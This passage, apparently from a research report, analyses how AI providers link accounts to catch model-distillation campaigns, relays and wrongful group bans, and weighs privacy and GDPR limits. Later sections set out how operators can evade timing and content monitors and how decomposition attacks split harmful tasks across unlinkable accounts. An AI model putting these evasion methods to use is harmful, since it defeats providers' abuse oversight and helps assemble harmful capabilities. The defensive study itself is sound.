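The table omits the February campaigns because Anthropic did not state how long they lasted. Their accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would be about 95 a day if the campaigns lasted a week, or 22 a day if they lasted a month.

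Averages can also hide a few very busy accounts. If 100 of Xiaomi's 1,500 accounts had sent half of its requests, they would have averaged about 100 a day each, and a volume limit might have caught those accounts and missed the rest. None of the disclosures shows how requests were distributed across accounts.

### OpenAI's search by prompt pattern

OpenAI's case concerned the reasoning its models write before they answer, which OpenAI hides from customers. The customer's software receives this reasoning as an encrypted block and returns it with each later request, so OpenAI does not have to store it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, explains that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption. In one method, described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based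 Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, they took a block from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to decrypt it.

The activity began at a low level on July 1. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, OpenAI then found related prompt patterns across a cluster of more than 15,000 users, and had fully disrupted it by July 28. The users in the two-day spike made up about a quarter of that cluster. That is close to the share of a campaign that Khilar's content monitor found in simulations, although some of the 15,000 users may have been unrelated to the original group.

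A shared prompt pattern shows that people use the same technique, which they may have copied from one another. Independent researchers tested a similar attack on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, so a search for the pattern could have found researchers as well as distillers. OpenAI is unsure whether all the operators were one actor. It attributes a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI did not disclose how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the extraction worked.

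Moving encrypted reasoning between accounts could itself help a provider link them. If the provider records which account received each block, and another account later submits that block, somebody must have passed it on. Unrelated customers would almost never do this by chance, but an honest company might if its software moves a conversation to a second account when the first reaches its limit. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which reported the same technique at Moonshot and DeepSeek, says it linked accounts this way.

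The signal may also be disappearing as providers close the loophole. OpenAI has blocked one way to replay another user's encrypted reasoning, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that reasoning from one recent Claude model can now be read only by the organisation that requested it. A provider could still log failed replay attempts.

OpenAI banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts and tightened its sign-up controls. Some of the traffic came through other companies' services, so OpenAI also worked with those companies to disrupt accounts there.

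### Google, the US government and the replies

Google's Threat Intelligence Group described campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts in February 2026, according to Khilar. That total does not show how hard the campaigns were to detect unless the number of accounts is also known. One account sending 10,000 prompts a day would reach 100,000 in ten days, and a volume limit would catch it. At the rate of Moonshot's relay, the same number of prompts would need about 1,800 accounts, and each would look like an ordinary user.

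OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek in a letter to a US House committee that month. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, quotes OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and used disguised third-party routers to get around its access restrictions. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that a White House memo in April described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

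On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies' list differs from Anthropic's in that it includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

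Several organisations now accuse the same companies, which makes it less likely that one provider made a mistake. But the accusations are not fully independent, because Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other AI companies and the authorities since February, and OpenAI passed its findings to government channels. If the first attribution of an address or pattern was wrong, others may have repeated the error.

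The accused companies have said little in public about the accounts. In July, before the September disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. China's embassy in Washington rejected earlier American accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's claims in October, The Straits Times reported.

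### Cases outside distillation

The dating-app network in Anthropic's September report is harder to recognise from its text than any of the distillation campaigns. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people over two weeks in April. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The studio deceived users by telling them that everyone on the service was human and charging them to keep talking, but neither fact was visible in any single exchange.

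The studio also divided the work among AI companies, so each provider saw only part of the operation. Claude ran the conversations, another company's small model suggested replies for hired workers, and an image model made profile pictures. The developers gave the apps' code different names in more than 20 versions to defeat the app stores' similarity checks.

Anthropic banned the studio's throwaway organisations and accounts that the studio's employees held directly. It has not disclosed how it first noticed the network or how many accounts the network had. It says it often disrupts accounts like these through broader action against proxy networks, so some might have been disrupted without anyone connecting them to a dating scam.

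A second case started with an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. Someone had created the account with a random email address shortly before using it. Anthropic linked it to a banned group of accounts because its operator logged in through proxies that the group had also used. But the account was a reseller's relay, and more than a dozen unrelated customers had sent tens of thousands of messages through it in a few days. One customer had written the grant application in about an hour.

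The shared proxies correctly showed that the account belonged to the reseller's network. A provider that took this as evidence about the scientist would have made a false merge and blamed the scientist for everything the other customers sent.

Anthropic judged several groups of criminals suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters to be part of one operation because their approaches and objectives were similar, although each group appeared to use its own tools and working methods. This is weaker evidence of common control than a shared proxy or payment card, because separate extortion gangs could also steal passwords, copy customer databases and demand payment in much the same way.

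### Bans within two hours

The best-known figures on enforcement come from Anthropic's October post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*. Khilar quotes its claim that Anthropic bans distillation accounts "often in less than two hours" after they join a campaign. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, an account would send about 70 requests in two hours. To keep up 3 million exchanges a day without raising the request rate per account, the operator would need about 42,000 new accounts every day. Quick bans can therefore make a campaign much more expensive even if the operator replaces every account.

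They would be less effective against a relay like Moonshot's, whose accounts averaged less than one request every two hours. The speed probably applies to accounts whose prompts openly try to extract reasoning, because a classifier can recognise such prompts almost immediately.

The false-positive rate below 0.1% comes from the same post. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* attributes the rate to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The rate does not measure how often Anthropic links the wrong accounts or bans the wrong customer.

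If the rate applies to individual requests and is close to 0.1%, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests can expect about one wrongful block. A single block does not necessarily lead to a ban, and Anthropic has not published its rule for when it does. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since September 24, so a wrongful block can cost a customer money even without a ban.

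### Missed campaigns and wrongful bans

All these disclosures describe campaigns that a provider caught, so the signals they report are a poor guide to what a careful operator leaves behind. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its own tools, intelligence partners and open sources among the ways the company discovers misuse. Some cases may therefore have begun with an outside tip, which would have given investigators a starting point, but the disclosures mostly do not identify those cases.

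Anthropic's estimate that new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90–99% has a similar weakness. Anthropic can only measure extraction by distillers it has recognised, so a campaign it never detected is missing from the totals both before and after the change. KultureGeek also points out that the drop does not show whether distillers gave up or moved to other providers.

Nobody has published an error rate for linking accounts in any of these cases. The closest public figures cover Anthropic's bans for every kind of violation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts from January to June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals. Anthropic reversed about 11% of appealed bans, or 0.4% of all bans. The share of wrong bans could be higher than 0.4%, because some wrongly banned customers never appeal, but it is probably well below 11%,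 because someone who runs thousands of scripted accounts has little reason to appeal each ban.

Neither percentage is very informative about distillation bans. Even if Anthropic had issued all of its tens of thousands of distillation bans in those six months, they would make up less than 1% of the total, so they could be wrong far more often than other bans without noticeably changing the overall figures.

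One group ban is known to have been a mistake. On April 18, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American payments company. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Anthropic cited "a high volume of signals" in its notice but did not identify them. Anthropic restored the accounts and apologised more than 15 hours after Belo's technology chief complained on X. Anthropic already knew the accounts belonged together, so the error was probably in judging the company abusive, not in linking its accounts. Because the ban covered the whole group, one mistaken judgment cut off more than 60 people at once.

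## Acting on an inferred group without harming legitimate users

A provider can link accounts correctly and still ban the wrong people, as Anthropic apparently did with the payments company Belo. That mistake is easier to make when the provider has only inferred that the accounts belong together, because many legitimate customers also use the same software, ask the same questions or buy through the same reseller.

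### Real links with innocent explanations

| Customers | What connects the accounts | What a reviewer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Company with one job queue | One program sends the requests through several keys | Whether one contract covers the keys, and which product uses the answers |
| Team running a benchmark | Several accounts work through one set of test questions | Whether the questions come from a public test and stop when it ends |
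| Reseller's customers | They share the reseller's servers, software and perhaps its bank card | Whether subjects, languages and working hours differ between accounts |
| School class | Students ask about the same assignment | Whether the accounts are older than the assignment and differ for the rest of the term |

In the first two cases one party does control all the accounts, so better evidence of common control only confirms a link that was never in doubt. The provider needs evidence about purpose. GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 test questions. An evaluation team can finish them in a day and then send the same questions to the next model. A distiller who stopped at 1,319 answers would have fewer than Khilar's simulated campaigns collected in a week.

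A reseller's customers are harder to judge as a group because one may be distilling the model while the other 200 write marketing emails. Labeling the whole group as either a campaign or innocent would therefore be wrong for some of its members.

### How often a blind alarm finds a campaign

Suppose that c campaign pools and b benign pools are active, and that a blind search finds both equally well, as timing methods roughly do. The share of its alarms that point to a campaign is then

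precision = c / (c + b)

Khilar calculates it for four cases:

| Benign pools per campaign (b/c) | Precision | Groups to review per campaign found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 101 |

Chance resemblance between independent users matters much less. In Khilar's live tests, the ring search never selected a simulated ordinary user's key in 2,000 opportunities, so the error rate is below about 0.15% per key, with 95% confidence.

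The Chutes traffic gives the only public estimate of b, a rough one. The three hours that Khilar studied had 7,694 active accounts and three rotating groups, or about one group for every 2,600 accounts. At that rate, a provider with 100,000 active accounts would have about 39 rotating groups. If all of them were benign and five campaigns were also running, 11% of blind alarms would be correct.

Some of the Chutes groups may themselves be abusive, which would make this estimate of b too high. But a provider that also flagged synchronised accounts would have more benign groups to review, such as those created by programs that compare models.

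A second signal helps only if it is rare in benign pools. Suppose the odds that a group is a campaign rather than a benign pool are 1 to 10, and that disposable email addresses appear in 60% of campaigns but only 5% of benign pools (both percentages are invented). Finding such addresses multiplies the odds by 12, to slightly better than even. If benchmark runs set off a content alarm as often as campaigns do, the alarm doesn't change the odds between those two.

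### What one wrong link does to a group ban

Suppose a provider correctly links a campaign's 50 accounts, then wrongly links one of them to the account of an employee at an unrelated company, perhaps because both used the same proxy service. The provider already treats the company's 60 accounts as one group, so this link adds all 60 to the campaign's group. With 1,225 correct links among the campaign's accounts and one wrong link, more than 99.9% of the inferred links are correct. But if the provider bans the whole group, 60 of the 110 banned accounts, or 55%, are innocent.

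Larger groups are more likely to include an outsider by mistake. If each campaign account has an independent 1% chance of being falsely linked to an outsider, a group of 50 campaign accounts has a 39% chance of containing at least one outsider. For a group of 500, the chance is over 99%.

A mistaken ban can also lead to others. The provider's records now list the company's cards, devices and office address as signals of abuse. When its employees open personal accounts to keep working, they look like a banned operator returning through new accounts, and each new ban seems to confirm that the first was correct.

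Before acting, the provider can remove each link in turn and see whether the group splits in two. If it does, abuse in one part is only weak evidence of abuse in the other, and the provider should judge them separately. A stricter rule would ban an account only if it matches several confirmed accounts on signals that a shared proxy service or reseller could not explain.

Even when the provider already knows the organisation, banning it can affect far more people than the evidence concerns. CafeF's *Anthropic khóa toàn bộ 110 tài khoản của cả công ty* describes an American farm-technology company whose 110 employees all lost access to Claude the same morning. Each received a separate email, and it took them about ten minutes of talking to each other to realise that Anthropic had suspended everyone. They never learned why, but guessed that questions about fertiliser or GPS satellites had triggered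 a filter. This is the company's account, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

According to CafeF, the company's API account kept working and running up charges, but its administrators could no longer log in to check them. The suspension therefore disrupted the staff but would not have stopped a dangerous company from continuing its abuse through the API.

### Matching the response to the evidence

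Let p be the probability that a group is a campaign. A response is worth its cost if

p × (harm it prevents) > (1 − p) × (harm to an innocent group)

At a precision of 0.09, an action is justified only if the harm it prevents when the group is abusive is about ten times the harm it does when the group is innocent. Keeping the group's request times for another month could meet that standard, but a ban usually could not. If a wrongful ban does 20 times as much harm as letting a campaign run for a few more days while the provider investigates, the probability that the group is abusive should be above 95% before the provider bans anyone.

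The scale below follows from this rule. It is a suggestion, and no provider has published one in this form.

| Response | What an innocent group loses | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|
| Longer logging of metadata | Some privacy | One alarm |
| Closer review of content | More privacy, especially if staff read the text | An alarm and a second signal that benign groups rarely show |
| Rate limit | Speed, and possibly a deadline | A tested link, and signs of abuse in part of the group |
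| Identity check | Time, personal documents, and access for people who cannot pass | The same, or a strong link to banned accounts |
| Ban | Access, stored work and any product built on the model | Evidence for each account, evidence of abuse, and a human review that has ruled out innocent explanations |

Severe harm can justify acting faster. If one account asks for help with a weapon, the provider can suspend that account based on the request, without first determining which other accounts belong to the same operator.

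A "tested link" needs a stricter threshold when the provider tests many groups. At a 1% threshold, 50 tests a day on unrelated accounts would produce a false link about every two days. Dividing the threshold by 50 keeps the chance of any false link that day to at most 1%, but the random-delay test then needs at least 4,999 redraws for its p-value to be small enough. Khilar suggests 10,000, which takes seconds per group. The stricter threshold protects unrelated users from false links, but it doesn't help a company whose accounts really do share a queue.

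Anthropic (2025) lists warning, suspension and termination as possible responses to a violation. In an earlier version of its help pages, Anthropic told API customers that warnings depend on its thresholds for violations across their entire API account. If such a threshold counts violations instead of measuring their share of traffic, a legitimate app with a million users could cross it through volume alone.

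Identity checks may be a harsher step than they seem, because innocent customers may lose their accounts even after verifying who they are. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collects complaints from people who lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which adds that Anthropic has not confirmed nationality as the reason. If the complaints are accurate, these customers proved their identity and then lost their accounts for a reason unrelated to their requests.

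Customers can challenge a restriction only if they know about it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to disclose when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. But notice also tells a real operator which accounts the provider suspects. Tests that use random delays or throttling work only while the operator doesn't know when they are happening. A reasonable compromise is to keep these tests short and secret, and to give notice of any lasting restriction.

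### Human review and appeal

Belo's case shows that human review alone is not enough. Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts* reproduces the notice, in which Anthropic said its team had reviewed the automated signals to validate them. A reviewer who sees only the signals that raised the alarm will tend to confirm it. The reviewer also needs the contract, the customer's line of business and a list of innocent explanations to rule out. For an established business, a phone call before the ban might settle the question within an hour.

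The notice was so vague that Belo had nothing specific to rebut. According to Mint, its technology chief complained that a Google form was the only way to appeal. He credited the restoration partly to the attention his posts attracted, which a small customer without an audience could not count on.

Anthropic requires customers to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and warns that replies are slower than normal. The farm company had heard nothing 36 hours after appealing. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs, the dates of any suspected compromise and details of unrecognised card charges. This information is useful for linked accounts because a thief may have sent the requests that connected the customer to a campaign. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *False Positive Account Deactivation* that the ban notice contained no appeal link, though nobody has confirmed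 that the ban was a mistake.

About one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeded in the first half of 2026, up from about 3% a year earlier. The increase could mean more wrongful bans or more careful reviews. 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) takes the low success rate as a sign that appealing is nearly pointless, which follows only if most of the people appealing were innocent. Outsiders can't tell whether they were.

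Group bans need their own appeal procedure. If 110 employees must each file a form about the same decision, different reviewers may reach different answers, and none may see the whole case. The provider should accept one appeal for the group, let an administrator file it while locked out, and send it to someone who did not make the original decision. If the appeal succeeds, the provider should also remove the group's cards, addresses and devices from its abuse records, or the next search may link the same people again.

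### Linking accounts as a loss of privacy

People have good reasons to keep accounts separate. An employee may use one account for work and another to ask about an illness. A journalist may keep research on a sensitive source away from an account in their own name. If a provider links a person's accounts because they share a laptop, it attaches a name to questions the person had asked anonymously, and a better linking method will do this more often.

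After Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure, PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of 'fraudulent accounts'* reported one reader's reaction that the company seemed able to de-anonymise its users fairly easily. The distillation campaigns involved far more traffic than one person's two accounts, so they don't show how easily Anthropic could identify an ordinary user. But the records are the same in both cases, and a shared device or card can link two accounts after very few requests.

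A customer appealing a link between accounts can best contest it if the provider reveals the other account and the shared signal. But if the link is wrong, this discloses a stranger's account, and if it is right, an employer appealing for its staff might learn about someone's private account. The provider could instead describe the type of signal, such as a shared payment card, and leave out the other account's details.

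Starting the search from a few confirmed accounts can limit the intrusion on other users' privacy. The provider still has to score every account, but it needs to keep only the highest scores and can discard the rest at once. Searching without such starting points and storing every suspected link would create a permanent record of who is connected to whom, mostly covering people who have done nothing wrong.

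### What routing records reveal without any text

Linking accounts by metadata can still raise a privacy problem, even though nobody reads the requests. Many applications use a router, a program that sends each request to a cheap or an expensive model depending on its content, so the choice of model can hint at the topic. Chen tested this on 1.7 million real requests.

Chen set RouteLLM, an open-source router, to send half of non-sensitive requests to the stronger model, then compared sensitive requests with non-sensitive ones of similar length. With repeated prompts removed, medical requests reached the stronger model 31 percentage points less often, and harassment and self-harm requests 19 points less often. Sexual requests reached it 10 points more often. A second router sent sexual requests to the stronger model less often, so an observer needs to know how each router behaves.

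One routing decision reveals little about a person, so Chen also tested whether a sequence of decisions could separate users who often asked medical questions (at least a fifth of their requests) from users who never did. Counting how many of a user's first 20 requests went to the stronger model gave an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.54 from request length alone. Only about 6% of the users in this comparison asked medical questions often, so most people near the top of a ranking by this count would probably be false positives. With a router that sorts requests by subject, the AUC was 0.92, which is high enough to worry employees whose company runs the gateway.

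These user-level figures are tentative. Language models labelled the medical requests with about 70% precision, below the 85% Chen had required in advance. The 0.71 also missed Chen's target of 0.75, and the 0.92 is probably too high because that router's own labels helped decide which requests the models examined.

The most successful mitigation, parity, groups requests by length and sends the same share of every category in each group to the stronger model. With accurate topic labels, it reduced the medical gap from 33 points (with repeated prompts included) to almost nothing, but with a lightweight topic classifier, about 15 points remained. On a separate benchmark, it lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Parity hides single requests much better than it hides people who often ask medical questions. Even with accurate labels, it only lowered the AUC for identifying those people from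 0.72 to 0.60.

Chen also tried forcing each user's requests to split evenly between the two models. After an even number of requests, an observer learns nothing from the totals. But the rule overrides only every second decision, and an observer who looked only at the other decisions reached an AUC of 0.73 after 20 requests, about the same as with no defence. Replacing detailed logs with monthly totals would not help much either, because without a defence the details added only about 0.02 to the AUC.

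Longer records improved the inference only slightly, with an AUC of 0.74 after 50 requests, so merging two accounts' logs would probably reveal little more about a person's topics. Linking the accounts can do more harm by attaching a name to the topics that can already be inferred from the logs.

### European limits on profiling and retention

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most linking because the records concern identifiable people. It still covers a hashed email address as long as the provider can connect the hash to its owner. The GDPR does not protect companies, so a business that loses its accounts has to rely mainly on its contract.

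The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated analysis of a person's behaviour or reliability, which probably covers a score for belonging to a campaign. The provider needs a legal basis for this scoring, most likely legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the interests of the people it profiles. The law's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest, which supports the provider's case, but only for processing that is strictly necessary. Health data has stricter rules, so a score that reveals who asks medical questions is harder to justify than one based on card numbers.

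Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a commercial analysis with no legal authority, lists the article among the rules that may apply to Anthropic's enforcement. Losing a casual chatbot account may not be significant enough, but losing a tool that someone's income depends on might be. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied the article to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, and found that the company's human review was little more than symbolic. A reviewer who approves every automated group ban would be open to the same criticism.

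The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to give reasons when it suspends an account over a user's content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions account-level actions for services within the Act's scope, but the Act's coverage of private conversations with a model is less clear than its coverage of social networks.

The GDPR lets a provider keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, without setting a number of days. Providers argue that detecting abuse requires a long history. When Anthropic extended retention to five years in 2025 for consumers who allow training on their chats, it argued that misuse classifiers improve when they learn from data collected over longer periods. This argument is partly sound, since history-based monitors and investigations both rely on stored records. Reviewers also need the evidence behind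 a ban to reconsider it.

But some of these needs do not require personal records. Khilar's query-only monitor can work with about 12 weeks of history, most of which can be averages and past scores that the provider keeps after deleting the text and account names. The provider would need the old text again only if it changed the embedding model. Tracing a campaign backwards does require records of individual accounts. A provider could keep those records for a short default period and extend it only for groups that a reviewer has marked as suspicious.

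## Where linkage fails against unlinkable identities

An unlinkable identity is an account that shares no usable linkage signal with the operator's other accounts. Whether a provider can do anything about such an account depends on why the signal is missing.

### Three reasons for a missing link

Sometimes linkage fails only because the signals are noisy. The operator's accounts differ from those of ordinary customers, but so slightly that chance hides the difference for an hour or a week, and more data solves the problem. The blind timing search on Chutes failed for lack of data, since detecting the simulated rings took about six hours of traffic and Khilar had one hour.

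In other cases the operator has deliberately removed certain signals, for example by paying for each account with a different card. Collecting more payment records will not help, because they contain no match. But the operator still has to send requests that serve the campaign's purpose, so the wording or timing of those requests may link the accounts.

The hardest case is traffic with the same statistical form as that of honest users. A campaign can achieve this without copying anyone's requests, as long as every pattern the provider could compute occurs equally often in its traffic and in that of some honest group. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better analysis will then help. The provider may be unable to tell the three cases apart, because the monitor raises no alert in any of them.

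### A limit on every detector

Khilar proves how little a provider can detect in the hardest case. Suppose that in a share q of ordinary weeks, some honest group behaves exactly as the campaign's accounts would, independently of everyone else. Suppose also that the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share a of ordinary weeks. Then

probability of detecting the campaign in a given week ≤ a / q

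The proof only requires counting weeks. Let a be 1% and q be 20%, and take 1,000 weeks without a campaign. The honest group appears in 200 of them, and the provider can allow ten false alarms. Even if all ten fall in those 200 weeks, the detector flags the group in only 5% of them. A week with the campaign looks the same as one of those 200 weeks, so the detector also catches the campaign at most 5% of the time. To catch it in 90% of campaign weeks, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 18% of weeks without a campaign.

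The limit applies to every test that uses the same records, including one run by a much more capable model. It matters only if the honest group appears often enough. If the group appears in 1% of weeks, the formula gives 100%, so it doesn't limit detection. If the group appears every week, the detector catches the campaign no more often than it raises false alarms.

The condition is strict because the accounts must match the honest group jointly, not just individually. Fifty accounts may each look like a student's but together work through one set of problems in a way no real class would. Most of the campaigns Khilar simulated differed from honest groups in a similar way, so the limit does not apply to them.

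### Timing patterns that no test can detect

In the timing study, Khilar proves a similar result. If an operator runs several independent programs, each using only its own account, the timestamps have the same form as those of several unrelated companies that each run one batch job. No timing test can flag these accounts more often than it flags such companies. The same is true if the operator sends requests at random moments on randomly chosen accounts, without waiting for earlier answers.

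The random-delay test doesn't solve this problem, because delaying one account has no effect on the others. In the live tests, it showed that each program waited for an answer before sending the next request on the same account. This effect was 30 to 44 standard deviations above chance, but legitimate batch jobs also produced an effect of about 30 standard deviations. The test therefore detected automation, which most providers allow.

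### Why relays are the hardest case for content

A distiller who works through a mathematics dataset stands out because few customers ask so many mathematics questions, but a relay's requests come from real people. Suppose each of the fifty accounts in the earlier homework app example carries roughly what one pupil would send. Any fifty pupils who use the model directly then form a matching honest group, and a large provider has such pupils every week. With q close to 1 and a at 1%, a monitor that uses only the text would detect the relay in at most about 1% of weeks.

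Real relays may not match ordinary users so closely. Six requests from six pupils sharing one account may vary more in topic, say from fractions to French verbs to volcanoes, than six from one pupil. A relay that forwards only the requests worth training on also changes the mix of topics. Khilar did not simulate a relay and calls doing so the most important open experiment. Anthropic did find several relays, so other records can still reveal them despite the limit on content signals.

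Distillers without users have to find or write requests that are both useful for training and typical of real customers, and there are not many of these. A relay has users, so it also avoids this shortage.

### How much a campaign can hide among ordinary requests

Khilar estimates how many useful requests such an operator can hide. Let p be the share of useful requests in ordinary traffic and n the number of requests the campaign sends. Against an ideal monitor, the operator can add only about

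√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/a))

useful requests to the p × n that ordinary users would have sent anyway. In WildChat, mathematics made up 1.48% of requests. A campaign that sent 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks would therefore include about 291 mathematics requests at the normal rate and could hide about 51 more. Because of the square root, the operator would have to send four times as many requests to double the extra 51.

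Real monitors fall far short of the ideal monitor, which is given the accounts to watch and what to look for. The hardest campaign to detect in Khilar's tests sent about 820 mathematics requests a week, and the hollowed monitor caught it in only 4% of weeks. By the same theory, the ideal monitor would need only a handful of those requests to detect it. Much of the gap between the two monitors presumably comes from not knowing which accounts belong together, so better linkage could still expose such a campaign.

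### What concealment costs a distiller

Requests that help hide a campaign usually teach the operator's model less. When Khilar replaced half of a mathematics campaign's requests with ordinary prompts, the small model's improvement fell by 48% for a campaign of 1,000 requests, 27% for 3,000 and 24% for 10,000. The ordinary prompts taught the model nothing about mathematics. The loss was smaller in larger campaigns, presumably because each additional answer adds less.

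Campaigns that escaped every content detector produced at most 42% of the improvement achieved by an undisguised campaign of the same size (4.4 percentage points against 10.4). The most effective one used problems that a language model had reworded to sound as if real users had written them. Only 7.9% of the rewordings passed as user-like, so the campaign drew on the equivalent of about 151 different problems.

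This small experiment used one 360-million-parameter model, one set of 400 test problems and two training runs per campaign. A gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more problems solved, so chance could easily move the 42% by ten percentage points. The model that reworded the problems was also small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a current model would probably write more convincing imitations. These drawbacks also apply only when the operator's model has to learn something new.

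A distiller may do better without hiding. Khilar's monitor typically caught an undisguised campaign in its first week, but the answers collected by then produced a gain of 8.8 points, twice what the best covert campaign gained from 3,000 requests. A weekly alarm is therefore too slow to make hiding worthwhile, but bans within two hours, which Anthropic reports for many accounts, could make it so.

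Avoiding timing detectors slows an operator down. Khilar simulated an operator who knows all of these detectors and has 40 accounts, using two separate hours of Chutes traffic as background. An evasion counted as successful if the classifier found no pattern, no statistic exceeded three standard deviations, and a search starting from a fifth of the accounts ranked the others with an AUC below 0.7. The table compares the speed of the best evasion with that of the same workers rotating openly through the accounts.

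| Workers running at once | Limit on each account | Speed kept in the two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 requests a minute | 98% and 106% |
| 8 | 3 requests a minute | 61% and 55% |
| 40 | 3 requests a minute | 83% and 87% |

Evasion greatly reduces the operator's request rate only when the limit is tight and there are few workers. If each of eight workers keeps to its own account, the operator uses only eight of the 40 accounts and can send at most 24 requests a minute under the tight limit. A looser limit or more workers would remove most of that reduction.

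Imitating the pace of real people slows an operator down much more. Workers that paused between requests like ordinary light users kept only 11–15% of their speed. But an operator has to do this only if the provider also looks for accounts that never rest, and that check will flag many legitimate scripts.

### Spreading requests thinly leaves hand-offs

An operator who spreads n slightly suspicious requests to avoid a content alarm needs, as before, at least

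M = n × e² / z²

accounts, where e is the average score of a request and z is the alarm threshold. Khilar proves that if only K workers can run at once, they have to switch accounts at least M − K times. Each switch by a worker that waits for its answers leaves a hand-off.

For a million requests, with e at 0.1 and z at 3, the operator needs 1,112 accounts. With 100 workers, this requires at least 1,012 hand-offs. The operator can avoid hand-offs entirely only by running 1,112 workers at once, each with its own account. Better disguise also weakens the trade-off, since halving e reduces the number of accounts needed to 278.

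The proof guarantees that hand-offs exist, but the provider still has to find them, which is especially hard if workers never return to an account they have left. An operator can easily run many workers, because each is a small piece of running code. This becomes harder if the provider limits simultaneous requests per organisation, or if each worker needs its own internet address or has to work at a human pace. Some operators can run many accounts in parallel, as the proxy network did when it ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

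For a harmful task of 20 requests, the formula gives M = 0.02. A single account would stay far below the alarm threshold, so the operator does not need to spread the work across accounts and the trade-off does not apply.

### Why a few requests escape these costs

Distillation takes many requests, so slowing them down can delay it considerably. If evasion leaves a distiller with 55–61% of the original speed, a three-month campaign takes about five months, and newer models may come out in the meantime. The same slowdown would add only a minute or two to a task of five requests.

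Decomposed tasks are often that small. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* splits each of 600 harmful goals into five questions, and the eight models it tested answered about 90% of the questions without even a partial refusal. The tasks in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* needed two to six pieces. A real attacker who makes mistakes and asks follow-up questions might need a few dozen requests.

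Brown and colleagues describe a man who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A few such questions would not noticeably change any statistic across a provider's whole traffic. The content monitor that Khilar tested considered only accounts with at least ten requests a week, so it would ignore an account used only for a five-request task.

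The tests on whole conversations showed that these attacks are much easier to catch when the provider knows which requests belong together. Pramod and colleagues found that mixing harmless requests into the attacks lowered detection rates by at most five percentage points.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* works out what an ideal defender could achieve without knowing who will combine the answers to different requests. This defender knows exactly what each answer would provide and which requests share an account. Honest customers also ask for each piece of the harmful task, and nothing distinguishes the attacker's request from theirs. To be certain of stopping the task, the defender has to refuse at least one of the pieces to everyone who asks for it.

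Suppose that stopping every task in this way, at the lowest possible cost, means refusing D honest requests. If the defender is willing to refuse only B of them on average, it cannot push the attacker's success rate on every task below

1 − B/D

The benchmark has 91 programming tasks for cyberattacks and 11,393 honest requests for pieces of those tasks. D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the honest requests. A defender that refuses only 1% of the honest requests, about 114, cannot guarantee an attack success rate below 94%.

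Practical monitors did worse. Of the eight tested, the best one that stayed within the limits on wrongful refusals let 97.6% of attacks through. At least 99% got through on kinds of task that had not been used to build or tune the monitors. A defender that knew who would receive each answer could stop every attack without refusing any honest request. Understanding requests better therefore cannot make up for being unable to link them.

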